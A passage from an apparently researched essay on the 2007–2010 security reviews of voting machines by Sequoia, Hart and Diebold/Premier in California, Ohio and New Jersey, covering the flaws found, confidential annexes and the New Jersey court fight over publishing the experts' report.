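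Pacific Design Engineering, a consulting firm, had examined Sequoia's system for Alameda County in 2006 and judged it much more favorably. The firm noticed several of the same weaknesses, including the fixed keys and unencrypted passwords, but it called the system "inherently secure" and expected network security and better procedures to deal with them. It was also reassured that attackers could not obtain and study the polling-place machines' operating software, as they could with Windows. The Santa Barbara team found that this unusual software made its attack easier to develop, because the software used memory in a simple, predictable way. Readers who saw only the two groups' conclusions would not have known that they agreed on many of the facts and differed mainly on how far procedures and secrecy could make up for weak software.

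### Hart

The central weakness in Hart's system was that its machines and office computers exchanged data over networks, and most of them accepted anything sent by what appeared to be another Hart component. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) emphasised that the open network connections were features Hart had designed, not programming errors. An attacker could use them in ways the company had never intended.

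A county computer could, for instance, instruct a polling-place machine to replace its own software, and the machine would do so without checking who had sent the instruction. Hart's programs also often failed to check data from other components before using it, so an attacker who had taken over a polling-place machine could use it to take over the county computer. The vulnerable programs included the one officials used to verify that their polling-place machines were working properly.

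Hart used cryptography on its memory cards, but with a single key for the whole county, and every polling-place device held a poorly protected copy of that key. An attacker who extracted it from one device could forge results for any device in the county.

The Hart system also failed to keep votes secret. It stored vote records in a scrambled order, but its log held a short numerical fingerprint of each record in the order people had voted. An official with access to both could match them and put the votes back in order. Anyone who had also noted the order of the voters could then work out each person's choices.

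### Diebold

The Diebold code was newer than the version that had leaked onto the internet, but many of the findings were familiar. One of the passwords was "diebold". The keys that protected smartcards and election data were still poorly protected. The software that read the removable memory cards contained buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into a part of its memory than will fit. An attacker can use the excess data to take control of the machine. The touch-screen machine stored votes in the order they were cast, along with the time, which weakened ballot secrecy here as well.

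Avi Rubin, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers who had studied the leaked code in 2003, pointed out that Diebold claimed to have fixed the problems his group had found. He thought the machines looked worse every time someone studied them. His *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) gave more examples, including vote counters that did not check whether they had exceeded their maximum value and a supervisor's PIN that the machine did not adequately protect. Rubin was hardly neutral about Diebold by then, but Florida's reviewers had reported the same PIN problem that week.

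The Diebold code team thought that fixing flaws one at a time was unlikely to make the system secure, because so many of them came from its basic design. The team called this "weakness-in-depth" in a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The team concluded that the safest repair was to redesign the system.

Diebold's documentation had faults that a review of the code could not have revealed. The company had given CIBER, the laboratory that tested its software, security policies that it would require customers to follow, but the policies in the customers' manuals were much less strict. CIBER's report on the software and its documents was only 16 pages long and did not describe the tests well enough for a reader to judge them. Wyle's report on the hardware was reasonably thorough. The documentation team could compare these papers because Bowen's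 office had obtained the confidential laboratory reports as well as the manuals.

### The same mistakes in three products

An attack on any of the three systems could spread like a virus. Malicious software on one voting machine could reach the county's central computer when officials collected the results. It could then spread to the county's other machines, at the next election for Diebold's equipment and as soon as officials connected each machine to the infected computer for Hart's. According to the Diebold report, quoted in Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007), an attack "could plausibly be accomplished by a single skilled individual" with temporary access to one machine.

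The Hart team tested some parts of its attack separately but did not have time to run the whole sequence from one polling-place machine to the rest of a county. Its finding that an attack could spread this way is best read as a well-supported expert prediction with some experimental confirmation.

In *Risks of E-voting*, Bishop and Wagner (2007) called the flaws "surprisingly similar across the three systems". Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist quoted by Schneier, made the same observation. All three vendors had used fixed keys, left the databases in their vote-counting software poorly protected, and stored votes in ways that endangered ballot secrecy. A different group reviewed each vendor's code, so the similarity is unlikely to come from one reviewer's habits. Bishop and Wagner blamed the market and the federal testing system, since vendors build what customers will buy and regulators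 will allow.

The teams' advice differed. The Sequoia team doubted that some components could be practically safeguarded unless the company redesigned the system. The Hart team (Inguva and colleagues) expected stricter polling-place procedures or small software changes to solve some of the problems, but thought others might need significant redesign. They deliberately offered no opinion on whether California should use the machines, because that also depended on procedures and policies they had not studied.

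### What the review could not establish

The reviewers did not confirm that the code they read was the code running in California's voting machines. The Sequoia team had executable programs for some of the components, but it lacked the build environment it needed to compile the source code and compare the results with those programs. Balzarotti and colleagues note that an exact comparison is sometimes impossible because the necessary tools are proprietary or no longer available.

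There was also some doubt about whether the test equipment was properly configured. The Diebold documentation team visited Sacramento on July 4 and compared the system there with the configuration that California had certified. Hoke and Kettyle report numerous differences, including a component the state had never certified and security settings that were largely disabled. A properly configured county system might therefore have lacked some of that installation's weaknesses, but no reviewer checked the counties' installations. The Santa Barbara team had less reason for doubt because it had received confirmation that its Sequoia equipment was set up as a county would use it.

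The review also did not rule out malicious code hidden by a dishonest programmer. Bowen told the July hearing that she had not asked the reviewers to look for any, or to investigate past elections. Blaze and colleagues warned that their method was particularly unlikely to find a carefully disguised back door. Blaze added on his blog that back doors, if any existed, would be "largely superfluous", because the ordinary mistakes already gave an attacker so many ways in. This is a good reason to fix the ordinary mistakes first, but it is not evidence that the software was free of malicious code.

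The most disputed limit of the review concerned county procedures. The Sequoia code team had the operating manuals but little information about what counties did in practice, and the state told it that the use of the machines in the field was outside its scope. The red teams deliberately left procedures out. The review therefore showed that the software would not protect an election by itself, but left open whether a county with good locks, careful staff and thorough audits would stop or detect an attack. Blaze and colleagues wrote that answering that question would take a separate study.

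They thought that California's usual checks, such as recounting 1 percent of the ballots, might be only marginally effective against tampering with election data. The red team had also easily bypassed the seals that Sequoia's own representatives had put on the touch-screen machines. The Hart team, however, expected a manual check of the paper records to defend against some of its attacks.

The limited reading time would have mattered most if the reviewers had found nothing. The Sequoia team read perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the code and found serious weaknesses, which nothing in the unread part could cancel out. If it had found none, the state would have learned very little about the rest. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought California had been lucky that the machines were bad enough for a rushed review to expose their flaws. He feared that a vendor with something to hide could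 stall until the reviewers had almost no time left, and that the state might then announce that the system had passed.

Schneier also complained that vendors had faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, but a day later he reported that Bowen had withdrawn approval from ES&S's InkaVote Plus. ES&S had missed the review altogether. The same penalty would do less to deter a vendor that supplied most of its material on time but delivered the most revealing part only a week before the deadline.

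## Dividing findings between a public report and a confidential annex

The public needs to know what is wrong with a voting machine's software, but hardly anyone outside the company can use a flaw's exact location in the code. The California and Ohio reviewers therefore split their findings in two. A public report described each flaw, what it meant for an election and how the team had found it. A confidential annex held proprietary details such as file names, function names and line numbers.

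In their report on Sequoia's system, Blaze and colleagues used numbered markers to link the public text to the confidential annex. Wherever they withheld a detail from the public text, they printed an asterisk and a number, which anyone with the annex could look up. Public readers could also see from the markers where something was missing.

### One finding in two documents

The first weakness on the Sequoia team's list is in WinEDS, the company's software for the election office. WinEDS kept its information in a database, and an administrator could limit what each type of user did there by ticking checkboxes, of which the team counted 615. But WinEDS also created an account for every user on the database itself, with full administrator rights. The password for that account was the user's own password plus the three-letter suffix that Wagner had shown in his talk, which was the same at every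 installation. A clerk with almost no rights in WinEDS who knew the suffix could log in to the database with an ordinary database program and change anything in it.

The public description has three markers: one at the suffix, one at the function that adds it, and one at the step in the login process that uses the function. A reader without the annex can still judge most of the finding, because the public text includes all the reasoning and shows why the 615 boxes give no protection if users can go around them. The team also described a test on the copy of WinEDS that Sequoia had installed in the Secretary of State's office. The reviewers took the username and password of a WinEDS account, added the suffix, and connected directly to the database.

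Such a reader has to trust the team's account of the code. According to the programmers' comments, the function encrypts the password, but the team reported that it only adds the suffix. Someone with the annex's line numbers could check this quickly, but only if they also had the source code. In practice that meant Sequoia, or a later reviewer with access to the same code.

The annex kept the suffix from the public but did little to keep it from dishonest election workers, the obvious attackers here. The public report explained that a WinEDS user could find the suffix with a free program that reveals the text behind the asterisks in a password box. A user who asked for a password reset might also see it on the administrator's screen. The suffix was short enough to guess by trying every possibility, since three letters allow only 17,576 combinations if they are all lower-case. Leaving it out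 of the public report respected Sequoia's claim to its code and perhaps slowed down an outsider who had never seen the software.

The team found that WinEDS did not encrypt its messages to the database, and demonstrated this on two computers in the locked room in Berkeley. When a reviewer entered a candidate named "orange", a third computer intercepted the message and changed the name to "purple". This finding has no markers because the evidence came from watching the network.

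Elsewhere the team published the programming mistake almost in full. The administrator's account, named "sa", was supposed to work without the suffix. At login, the software correctly checked whether the *username* was "SA". When the administrator changed the password, a different part of the software mistakenly checked whether the new *password* was "SA". It almost never was, so WinEDS added the suffix and locked the administrator out. Two markers give the locations of the checks, but a county could confirm the bug without them by changing the administrator's password on a spare computer.

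The team published some names from the code. Its public table of the keys built into Sequoia's products gives the encryption method and purpose of each key and, for several, the programmers' own names. The table omits the keys' values, which an attacker would need. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since readers can see how many parts of the system depended on fixed keys without being able to use the keys.

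### Attack details that reviewers held back

File names and line numbers are sensitive mainly because they belong to the vendor. Attack instructions can be dangerous even if the vendor has no claim to them, and California's security plan for the red teams had a separate category for such information. The California Secretary of State listed a statement by Wagner on protecting security-sensitive information first when posting the source code reports.

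Two reviews disclosed different amounts about similar attacks on Diebold's paper records. The touch-screen machine printed each voter's choices on a paper roll behind a plastic cover, for use in hand recounts. California's red team reported a way to damage this record but left the details out of its public report. In *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, Butler, Enck and colleagues describe a similar attack that they developed for Ohio a few months later. An attacker could use a syringe to inject a common household substance through a gap in the cover, making the printing unreadable without disturbing a seal. They included a photograph of a ruined record but did not name the substance.

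Ohio's version is more useful to an election official than a general warning that someone could damage the paper record, because a county that knows about the gap in the cover can block it and tell poll workers what to watch for. Naming the chemical would have helped only an attacker. California's caution had some justification, since its report came out about six months before a presidential primary and a county can't replace thousands of printer covers quickly. But the red team's omission made it harder for other researchers to tell whether they had found the same flaw or a new one. Butler and colleagues had a similar difficulty with an attack on Hart's memory cards, which the red team had mentioned without specifying the threat or the method.

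### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a study in 2007 that tested this division more thoroughly, because its reviewers wrote a confidential annex and also needed earlier teams' annexes. McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007) did the security part of the study, published in *EVEREST* ("Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment, Standards and Testing").

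Three teams divided the vendors among themselves. Two of the teams reviewed ES&S because no one had yet reviewed its whole system in detail. Florida's reviewers had read only the software of the company's touch-screen machine.

| Vendor | Reviewers | Lines of source code |
|---|---|---|
| ES&S | University of Pennsylvania (seven people, source code); WebWise Security (eight people, attacks on the machines) | nearly 670,000 |
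| Hart | Pennsylvania State University (six people, both tasks) | over 360,000 |
| Premier, formerly Diebold | The same Pennsylvania State University team | over 330,000 |

Many of the reviewers had examined voting systems before. Matt Blaze led the University of Pennsylvania team, and the eight people from WebWise were the same eight who had attacked Sequoia's machines for California. Patrick McDaniel led the Penn State team, which Harri Hursti joined after dropping off California's list.

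The Penn State team had roughly 115,000 lines of code per person to read and the University of Pennsylvania team about 96,000, compared with about 100,000 for the earlier Sequoia team in Berkeley. Aviv, Cerný and colleagues report in *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System* that the ES&S code was in twelve programming languages. They concentrated on the parts most likely to cause trouble, such as cryptography and the handling of incoming data, and did not try to read all the code.

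The state had planned to begin in early September, but the source code did not arrive until October 1. A usable set of machines came around October 10, and more equipment kept arriving until early November. The teams had finished most of their review by November 19 and spent much of the remaining time writing. They delivered the report on December 7, and Brunner published it a week later.

The Ohio review improved greatly on California's by giving each team the code and the machines at the same time. Reviewers who found a weakness in the code could immediately test it on a machine.

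One result was an attack on Hart's touch-screen system that Butler and colleagues called "ghost voting". They found that Hart's polling-place controller accepted simulated button presses from a computer plugged into it. In slightly over two hours, they wrote a program of about 200 new lines that voted by itself every 20 to 30 seconds and approved the printed paper record each time. Hart's central software counted the votes, and the logs contained no sign of a problem. The team recommended such demonstrations because a vendor given only a description of the code could argue that the attack would never happen in practice.

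In Ohio, the vendors still withheld code they had licensed from other companies, saying their licences did not allow them to share it. Premier did not supply a computer with the tools for building its software until November 16, when the team was already turning to its report, and Hart and ES&S never supplied one. So the Ohio teams, like the Sequoia team, could not confirm that the code they read was the code in the machines.

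### A second reviewer for every flaw

The Penn State team had a rule for deciding what went into its report. Each possible vulnerability had to pass through four steps:

1. A reviewer identifies a possible vulnerability or an area of concern.
2. The reviewer analyses the source code in detail, carries out the attack, or does both.
3. The reviewer writes a description detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.
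4. A member of the team who had no part in the discovery confirms it independently.

The rule guards against misreading a complicated program and reporting a flaw that isn't there, which is easy to do in a rushed review. For example, the Sequoia team found a dangerous-looking error in WinEDS but noticed that a setting elsewhere seemed to prevent the faulty code from running. A tired reviewer could overlook such a setting, but a colleague who starts from the written description has a fair chance of catching it. Vendors would seize on any false finding, so one error could damage the credibility of the other findings.

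The second step does not require a working attack, so a flaw could enter the report based on two people's reading of the code. Sometimes a full test was also too risky. Premier's electronic poll book, a small computer that replaced the printed list of voters, appeared to install new system software from any memory card without checking where it came from. The reviewers saw it accept their files but stopped before the installation finished because it might have destroyed the machine. The colleague in the fourth step belonged to the same team, so this check, though careful, could not replace an outside one.

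The written descriptions also supplied the material for the annex. Butler and colleagues recommended that the descriptions include line numbers, code samples, and file and function names, which a public report has to leave out. A team that follows the rule will have written most of the confidential version before it starts on the public one.

### What the Ohio teams found

All three teams concluded that the systems could not guarantee a trustworthy election. They found ways to defeat every system they received, often without leaving a trace. They believed that only a fundamental redesign would make the technology trustworthy, and wrote that for now security depended almost entirely on the physical procedures of election staff. Aviv and colleagues reported that a voter with a handheld computer and a small magnet could secretly erase all the votes and logs on an ES&S touch-screen machine.

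In nine weeks, the Penn State team doubled the number of publicly known vulnerabilities in Premier's systems and found 27 new ones in Hart's by its final count. The reviewers were finding flaws faster at the end than at the beginning, so they expected there were many more to find.

McDaniel and colleagues' annex has headings for 49 Premier issues from earlier studies and 48 new ones. Of the new issues, 33 are in four components that nobody had reviewed before, including the poll book and a security program that Ohio had added to its counties' central computers. Most of the doubling therefore came from reviewing more equipment. The other 15 new issues came from re-examining machines that several teams had already studied. The totals also depend on how a team divides flaws into separate issues, and each issue counts once, whether it is a printer wire that anyone could cut or an attack that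 could change an election.

But the new poll book did not check its software updates, the same flaw that Hursti had described in Diebold's touch-screen machine in 2006. Publishing that finding had not kept the company from repeating the flaw in a different product.

### Finding the same flaws again

The Penn State team began by confirming what earlier studies had reported about Hart and Premier. This would give the public independent evidence and help the team learn how the systems worked. The annexes from California and Florida would have shown the team where to look in almost 700,000 lines of code.

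At first both vendors, Premier and Hart, refused to let the team read the unredacted reports, for reasons that McDaniel and colleagues found unclear. After many weeks of negotiation with the Ohio Secretary of State's office, Premier agreed to show the team the unredacted California and Florida reports on November 19, by which time most of the reviewing was over. The reviewers had to read them in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, under the supervision of lawyers and with restrictions on taking notes. Hart never let the team see its unredacted reports.

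So the team had to search for flaws that others had already found. The annex headings list 34 earlier Hart issues in addition to Premier's 49, for a total of 83. Butler and colleagues wrote that they sometimes spent many hours following obscure code through dozens of files to recover a minor detail needed to confirm a known vulnerability. They did not record the total time, but McDaniel and colleagues wrote that the lost time reduced the study's scope and depth.

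Finding 14 in California's public report on Hart's code was that a corrupted memory card could crash Tally, the Hart program that adds up the votes. The Ohio team searched for the flaw but, without the annex, could neither confirm it nor rule it out. A county using Hart's system therefore had only one team's report of the flaw, even though two states had reviewed the program.

It is hard to see what the vendors protected by refusing. The Ohio reviewers already had the source code, which was the trade secret, and the annexes mostly described places in it. The vendors may have worried about more copies of a list of weaknesses circulating, which would be a reasonable concern with strangers, but these reviewers had already promised confidentiality and the state had hired them to find weaknesses. The restriction also benefited the vendors, because time the team spent on old flaws left less time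 to look for new ones. There is no evidence that the vendors intended this.

Rechecking old findings did have some value. Hart's system gave each voter a code to enter at the machine, and the California review had found a way to generate these codes rapidly, apparently up to a limit of 150 at a time. The Ohio team generated more than 10,000. A team that only copied the California result from an annex would have repeated the mistaken limit. But a team that reads an annex can still rerun the test, and has more time to do so.

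### How an annex can add nothing and still be needed

When Brunner released the Ohio report, the three team leaders, McDaniel, Blaze and Vigna (2007), assured readers in *EVEREST Review of voting systems in Ohio* that the public version contained all of their findings. They wrote that the confidential version had references to the vendors' code but "no substantive additional technical insights". Yet McDaniel also joined Butler in complaining that the team lost hours because it couldn't read earlier annexes. That complaint seems hard to reconcile with the claim that the confidential version added so little.

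The two statements can both be true mainly because they concern different readers. A member of the public who reads that Sequoia's WinEDS adds the same suffix to every password knows everything important about the flaw without the file name. A new reviewer with the source code also understands the flaw, but has to find one small function in a program of about 449,000 lines. The annex gives its location. That information is trivial for someone deciding whether to trust the machine but valuable for someone who has to check the claim or fix the code.

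The two statements also refer to different annexes. The team leaders were describing the one they had written, while the Penn State team had lost time over those from California and Florida. Some of the earlier confidential material may well have been more substantial. California's red team had withheld the details of its attack on the paper record, and the finding about Tally suggests that the public report on Hart's code did not always give experts enough information to recognise the flaw.

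The public must rely on the team leaders' description of the Ohio annex, but can partly check it because the team leaders left the headings of the confidential chapters in the public report. Under each heading, a short notice marks the missing text and gives the number of the public section on the same issue. If the headings are complete, the annex has no extra chapter of secret vulnerabilities. Of the 27 new Hart issues, 24 have a confidential entry, and the other three involve simple physical damage or tampering, such as cutting the printer's wires.

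The headings also give some reason to doubt that the annex consists only of references to source code. For instance, it has a confidential entry for cutting the wires of *Premier's* printer, a physical attack with no line of code to cite. The entry may contain instructions for repeating the test, as the team's third step required, or it may be almost empty. Neither possibility contradicts the team leaders, since instructions for cutting a wire are hardly a technical insight. But whether an annex contains such instructions matters when deciding who may read it, because step-by-step instructions are more useful to an attacker than a list of file names.

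Keeping such details in a confidential annex may protect voting systems less than it seems to. McDaniel and colleagues thought that someone with only limited access to the machines could have found most of the problems in their report. Aviv and colleagues mention that a security company, MicroSolved, tested voting systems for Ohio at the same time without source code and also found many vulnerabilities. An attacker with a machine and some patience could apparently find vulnerabilities without the annex, while honest reviewers with a deadline depended on it most.

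Butler and colleagues therefore recommended that later official studies receive the full private reports at the start, under suitable nondisclosure agreements. The best time to arrange this is before the first review, when the state still has something the vendor wants. An agreement could give later reviewers, whichever state hires them, access to the annex on the same confidentiality terms as the source code. Ohio had to ask for California's and Florida's annexes after those reviews had ended, when the vendors could delay or refuse without losing anything.

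## When a court sets the terms: New Jersey, 2008

California, Florida and Ohio commissioned their own reviews. In New Jersey, the review was part of a lawsuit over the state's voting machines, and the experts worked for the plaintiffs, so a judge set the terms. She gave the experts the right to publish on a fixed date, suspended that right eight days beforehand, and restored most of it shortly before the 2008 presidential election.

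The machine was Sequoia's AVC Advantage, a 200-pound box on wheels that 18 of the state's 21 counties used. Voters pressed buttons behind a large printed sheet, and the machine kept no paper record of individual votes.

### The threat to Union County

After the presidential primary of February 5, 2008, county clerks noticed that some machines' printouts showed more votes in one party's primary than voters who had taken part in it. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues report in *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* that this happened on at least 37 machines in at least eight counties. The two totals typically differed by one vote, and state officials said the outcome was unaffected. But the state had maintained until then that the machines were 100 percent accurate, and at least one of the two totals had to be wrong.

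Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing buttons in an unusual order. Union County officials wanted an independent opinion and planned to send machines to Princeton computer scientists Ed Felten and Andrew Appel. On March 14, Sequoia vice president Edwin Smith emailed them that the county would violate its licence by sending the machines and that Sequoia had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis". He added that the company would also act against publication of its software, the software's behavior or "reports regarding same". Felten published the email in *Interesting Email from Sequoia*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

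That went well beyond protecting trade secrets, because the totals a machine prints are part of its behaviour and the clerks already had the printouts. But the licence bound the county, not the professors, and Sequoia threatened the county with legal action too. On March 18 the officials withdrew their request, as Mark (2008) reported in *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure*.

California had prepared for this kind of threat. According to a commenter on Felten's post, apparently one of the California reviewers, the University of California had employed all of them so that the state could shield them if a vendor sued them personally. Lawyers had spent a lot of time settling on that arrangement. Felten and Appel, working from a county's informal request, had no comparable protection.

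### How the plaintiffs got the code

Sequoia's threat did not stop a lawsuit already under way. In October 2004 a state legislator, a voter and two peace groups had sued New Jersey over its paperless machines. Penny Venetis of Rutgers Law School represented them. The plaintiffs argued that nobody could tell whether the machines counted votes as cast, as the state's constitution and election law required. A judge dismissed the case in 2005, and an appeals court revived it in 2006. By then the legislature had required machines to produce a paper record from January 2008. The state missed that deadline, and Judge Linda Feinberg of the Superior Court ordered a trial.

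In a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence that the other side or a third party holds. The plaintiffs issued subpoenas for the voting machines and source code in March. In *Certification of April 16, 2008*, Appel (2008) explained to the court why he needed each of 13 items. He asked for both a machine that had printed inconsistent totals and one that had not, to find out whether the fault affected every AVC Advantage.

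Sequoia "vigorously protested", according to Appel and his colleagues, and asked to join the case only to defend its intellectual property during the examination. Feinberg agreed. This was fair, since her order would affect the company's property, and it let Sequoia argue about the terms directly and come back to the judge later.

In a sworn statement of April 7, which Appel quoted, Smith argued that the source code would reveal what was unique about Sequoia's program. He also opposed giving the experts unrestricted access to the machines alone, because a sophisticated expert could decode the software from the chips. Appel replied that Smith was trying to have it both ways, and that decoding the software would waste the time of experts who were working unpaid. Smith's two arguments are consistent as reasons to restrict access, but in making the second he in effect admitted that a criminal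 with a machine could decode the software too.

His most useful argument was that Sequoia had already let outsiders read its code, since it had supplied code to California knowing that the state would pass it to academic experts. Appel attached a nondisclosure agreement from that review, which he described as between California and its Princeton team. That suggests the California reviewers promised confidentiality to the state and not to the vendors. Sequoia said in a statement quoted by eWeek that it routinely gave source code to testing laboratories and state governments "under suitable protective agreements". It apparently objected to these particular readers, who worked for its customer's opponents.

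Feinberg first suggested that Appel briefly visit a warehouse to inspect the machines. The plaintiffs explained that the work would take a team, a laboratory and several months. Appel told the court he would need about as many people and as much time as California's reviewers had.

### Two protective orders

On May 19 Feinberg issued a protective order that let the plaintiffs' experts examine two machines at State Police headquarters. The order barred them from sharing "any conclusions or comments concerning the inspection or testing" while the case was in the courts. The experts refused to start. In NPR's *N.J. Voting Machines May Be Tested for Accuracy*, Venetis called the order a "pyrrhic victory" because the experts could report their findings only to the court.

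The American Civil Liberties Union and New Jersey media organisations also challenged the restriction, arguing that the public should see the results before the presidential election. Feinberg reversed it on June 20, according to a *Star-Ledger* story quoted in CTVotersCount's *Democracy Too Important To Hide Under Trade Secrets*. It is hard to know how much the experts' refusal contributed. But they refused before anyone had seen the code, when they had nothing to lose by walking away and their departure would have left the plaintiffs without their main evidence. If they had started work under the May order and objected later, they would have been bound by it.

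The new order allowed up to nine computer scientists to work for 30 days in a room at State Police headquarters. They could connect their computers to one another but not to the internet, and could use USB drives to move files onto the computers but not off them. They could publish their findings 30 days after delivering the report to the court, as long as they did not reveal the source code or Sequoia's trade secrets. Appel and colleagues wrote that the order "equally dissatisfied all the parties".

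The experts delivered the report to Sequoia as well as to the court and the state, so the 30-day wait gave the company time to read it and object. Appel's accounts of the order describe no procedure for deciding an objection.

Six unpaid reviewers, including Appel and Harri Hursti, examined two machines from Union County about four months after Sequoia had stopped the county from sending its equipment to Appel. The source code came to almost 130,000 lines, but only 38,000 without comments and blank lines. The Sequoia team in California had assumed a rate of 100 lines an hour. At that rate, each reviewer could read a sixth of those 38,000 lines in about 63 hours, so a complete reading was realistic, as it had not been in California.

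The experts did not get all the source code, even with a court order. They could use WinEDS, Sequoia's software for the election office, but did not have its source code. The AVC Advantage contained a second computer, which read the ballot aloud to voters who could not see or read it. The court had ordered Sequoia and the state to supply this computer's code, but the experts never received all of it or the tools for building it, so they had to copy the finished programs out of the machine's memory and study those.

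### The suspension

The experts delivered their report on September 2, so they could publish it on October 2. On September 24, Feinberg orally ordered the plaintiffs not to release it or discuss its conclusions in public. Appel, who was not a neutral observer, wrote in CITP's *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* (2008) that she issued the order "with great reluctance" after Sequoia's attorney "grossly mischaracterized" the report. He did not repeat what the attorney had told her.

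Sequoia then filed a motion claiming that parts of the report revealed trade secrets. Such a claim is a good reason to withhold the disputed passages, since publication can't be undone, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of the report. The plaintiffs complained that Feinberg had restricted speech before Sequoia had filed any motion or written argument, and that the company had not shown that it would suffer imminent harm or was likely to win.

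The delay was worse because state legislators had asked to read the report and voters were deciding whether to request a paper absentee ballot for the November 4 election. Appel pointed out that even the governor and the Secretary of State were not allowed to read it.

On October 17 Feinberg allowed and encouraged the experts to publish the report with redactions. Sequoia had asked her to remove many paragraphs. She withheld four paragraphs and six appendices until she could hold a hearing on the trade-secret claims. The rest of the 158-page report came out 15 days late, 18 days before the election.

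The four paragraphs were in chapters on how someone could install software on the machine's second computer and how a virus could spread through it. Neighbouring paragraphs gave readers the general idea. The titles of the missing appendices stayed in the table of contents, and some revealed the appendices' conclusions. One appendix explained how someone could put the shuffled ballot records back in order and violate voters' privacy. Readers knew about such claims but could not see the experts' evidence for them.

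The experts expected Feinberg to rule on the withheld passages before the end of 2008. She signed an order on October 5, 2010, allowing Appel to release the whole report. Appel called this complete vindication in his announcement (CITP 2010). By then the public had waited almost two years for the passages, and Feinberg had already tried and decided the case.

### A breach by the lead expert

Feinberg found that Appel had violated the court's terms twice, by sharing the report's contents with the plaintiffs in a similar case in Louisiana and by showing the report to Felten. Forester's *Professor in vote machine case reprimanded* reports that Feinberg ordered him to apologise to the court and pay attorney's fees, and that he paid Sequoia $1,000.

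Felten was also an expert for the New Jersey plaintiffs, but he had not joined the examination team. Feinberg pointed out at a November hearing that Felten "had not signed any agreement". A protective order should therefore name everyone who may read a draft, because colleagues on the same case may assume they can share it. Sequoia's spokeswoman, Michelle Shafer, said violations could damage the company, whose officials feared competitors might copy its proprietary information. The court was able to penalise the breach without keeping the report from the public.

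### What the experts found

In *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine*, Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2008) traced the February discrepancies to two programming errors. One, the "option switch bug", could give a voter the wrong party's ballot after a poll worker pressed certain buttons. Sequoia had been partly right, because poll workers' actions did trigger the fault, but the software should not have allowed it.

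The most serious finding was that an attacker could replace the machine's vote-counting software by prying one chip out of its socket and pushing in another. The experts wrote a vote-stealing program and showed they could install it in seven minutes. The program could change all the electronic records of the votes so that the records agreed with each other, and there was no paper record to check them against.

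The machine could also lose votes without any attack. If a poll worker forgot to activate it, the machine still lit up the voter's choices and kept displaying "VOTE RECORDED THANK YOU" from the previous voter. The experts could not measure how often the machine lost votes this way, because they had not studied real voters using it.

Sequoia and the state replied with their own reports, arguing that the experts had removed many of the standard security features before testing and that the conditions did not resemble a real election. The state's expert was Michael Shamos, who had defended electronic voting before Congress in 2004.

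### Losing the case

The trial took 25 days between January and May 2009. On February 1, 2010, Feinberg rejected essentially all of the plaintiffs' constitutional and statutory claims. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, described her reasons in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie* (2013). She accepted that Appel had hacked the machine but found no proof that anyone could do it outside an "academic setting". She reasoned that Appel had a month with the machine and a team of highly trained experts, while a real attacker would have to work around election officials and the public. She also believed Shamos, who had testified that viruses were not a legitimate risk.

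The plaintiffs objected that Feinberg had set the conditions for the tests and then used those conditions to discount the results. The appeals court held that she was entitled to do both. She was right that an attack in a locked room does not show how likely an attack is in an election, but her reasoning applies better to writing a vote-stealing program than to installing it. The experts needed weeks to prepare, but someone who already had the program would need only a few minutes alone with a machine. The experts' report included photographs of machines left unattended in public places.

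The legal question was whether the state had violated its constitution or election laws, and using an insecure machine does not necessarily violate either. Feinberg considered the use of paperless machines a reasonable regulation of elections. The legislature had also suspended its requirement for paper records in March 2009, until funding was available.

But the state did not win every technical argument. Shamos agreed with Appel that the usual pre-election test would not detect fraudulent software. Feinberg had concluded that the duplicate records in the machine's four internal memory areas let voters verify their votes, but the appeals court disagreed and accepted that an attacker who had hacked one area could manipulate all four.

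Feinberg also ordered improvements, even though the plaintiffs had lost. The state had to add two people who understood computer systems to the committee that examined voting machines, and tighten security for the machines and the computers that tallied the votes. Appel alleged in Freedom to Tinker's *Appeal filed in NJ voting-machines lawsuit* (2011) that the state never complied with the security measures. In June 2011 the state approved new software for the machines, which it said Sequoia's successor had prepared in response to the plaintiffs' concerns. Appel disputed that the software solved the important security problems.

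In September 2013 the appeals court upheld most of Feinberg's decision but sent the case back for a hearing on pre-election testing. The court was concerned because testing before a 2011 primary in Cumberland County had missed an official's programming mistake, which gave two candidates' votes to their opponents. The apparent losers uncovered the mistake by collecting sworn statements from more than 28 voters who said they had voted for them. The judges thought nobody would have discovered it in an election with 10,000 votes.

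The plaintiffs lost on their main claim in the 2010 ruling, and Shafer said afterwards that they had "lost their case", according to Yahoo News. But the experts' right to publish did not depend on the plaintiffs winning, so the public could read the experts' evidence 15 months before Feinberg ruled and later compare it with her reasons.

### Deciding disputed passages

New Jersey's experience is a good argument for having someone independent decide which passages a report must leave out. Sequoia wanted many paragraphs removed, Feinberg withheld a few, and the public eventually got them all. The passages might still be secret if Sequoia had held a veto, but experts deciding alone might have published a trade secret by mistake, which Sequoia could not have undone.

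The June order set a date for publication, but the dispute had no comparable deadline. Sequoia had the report for 22 days before Feinberg suspended its release. An agreement with the same 30-day wait could give the vendor two weeks to list the passages it disputes, with a reason for each, and the independent decision-maker the next two weeks to rule on them. Passages the vendor did not list in time would stay in the report.

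The agreement should also require publication of everything else on the original date. Withholding a few passages for two years harmed the public less than withholding the whole report for 15 days just before a presidential election. A reviewer who relies on a court may not get such terms, because a judge can change the order. A federal court in Georgia later kept an entire report on voting machines sealed.

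Redactions also need an expiry date, because a vendor has little reason to settle the dispute quickly while the text stays secret. If Feinberg's redactions had lapsed at the end of 2008, when the experts expected her ruling, Sequoia would have had to prove its claims by then or see the passages published before the trial began.

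## How vendors answered and what officials decided

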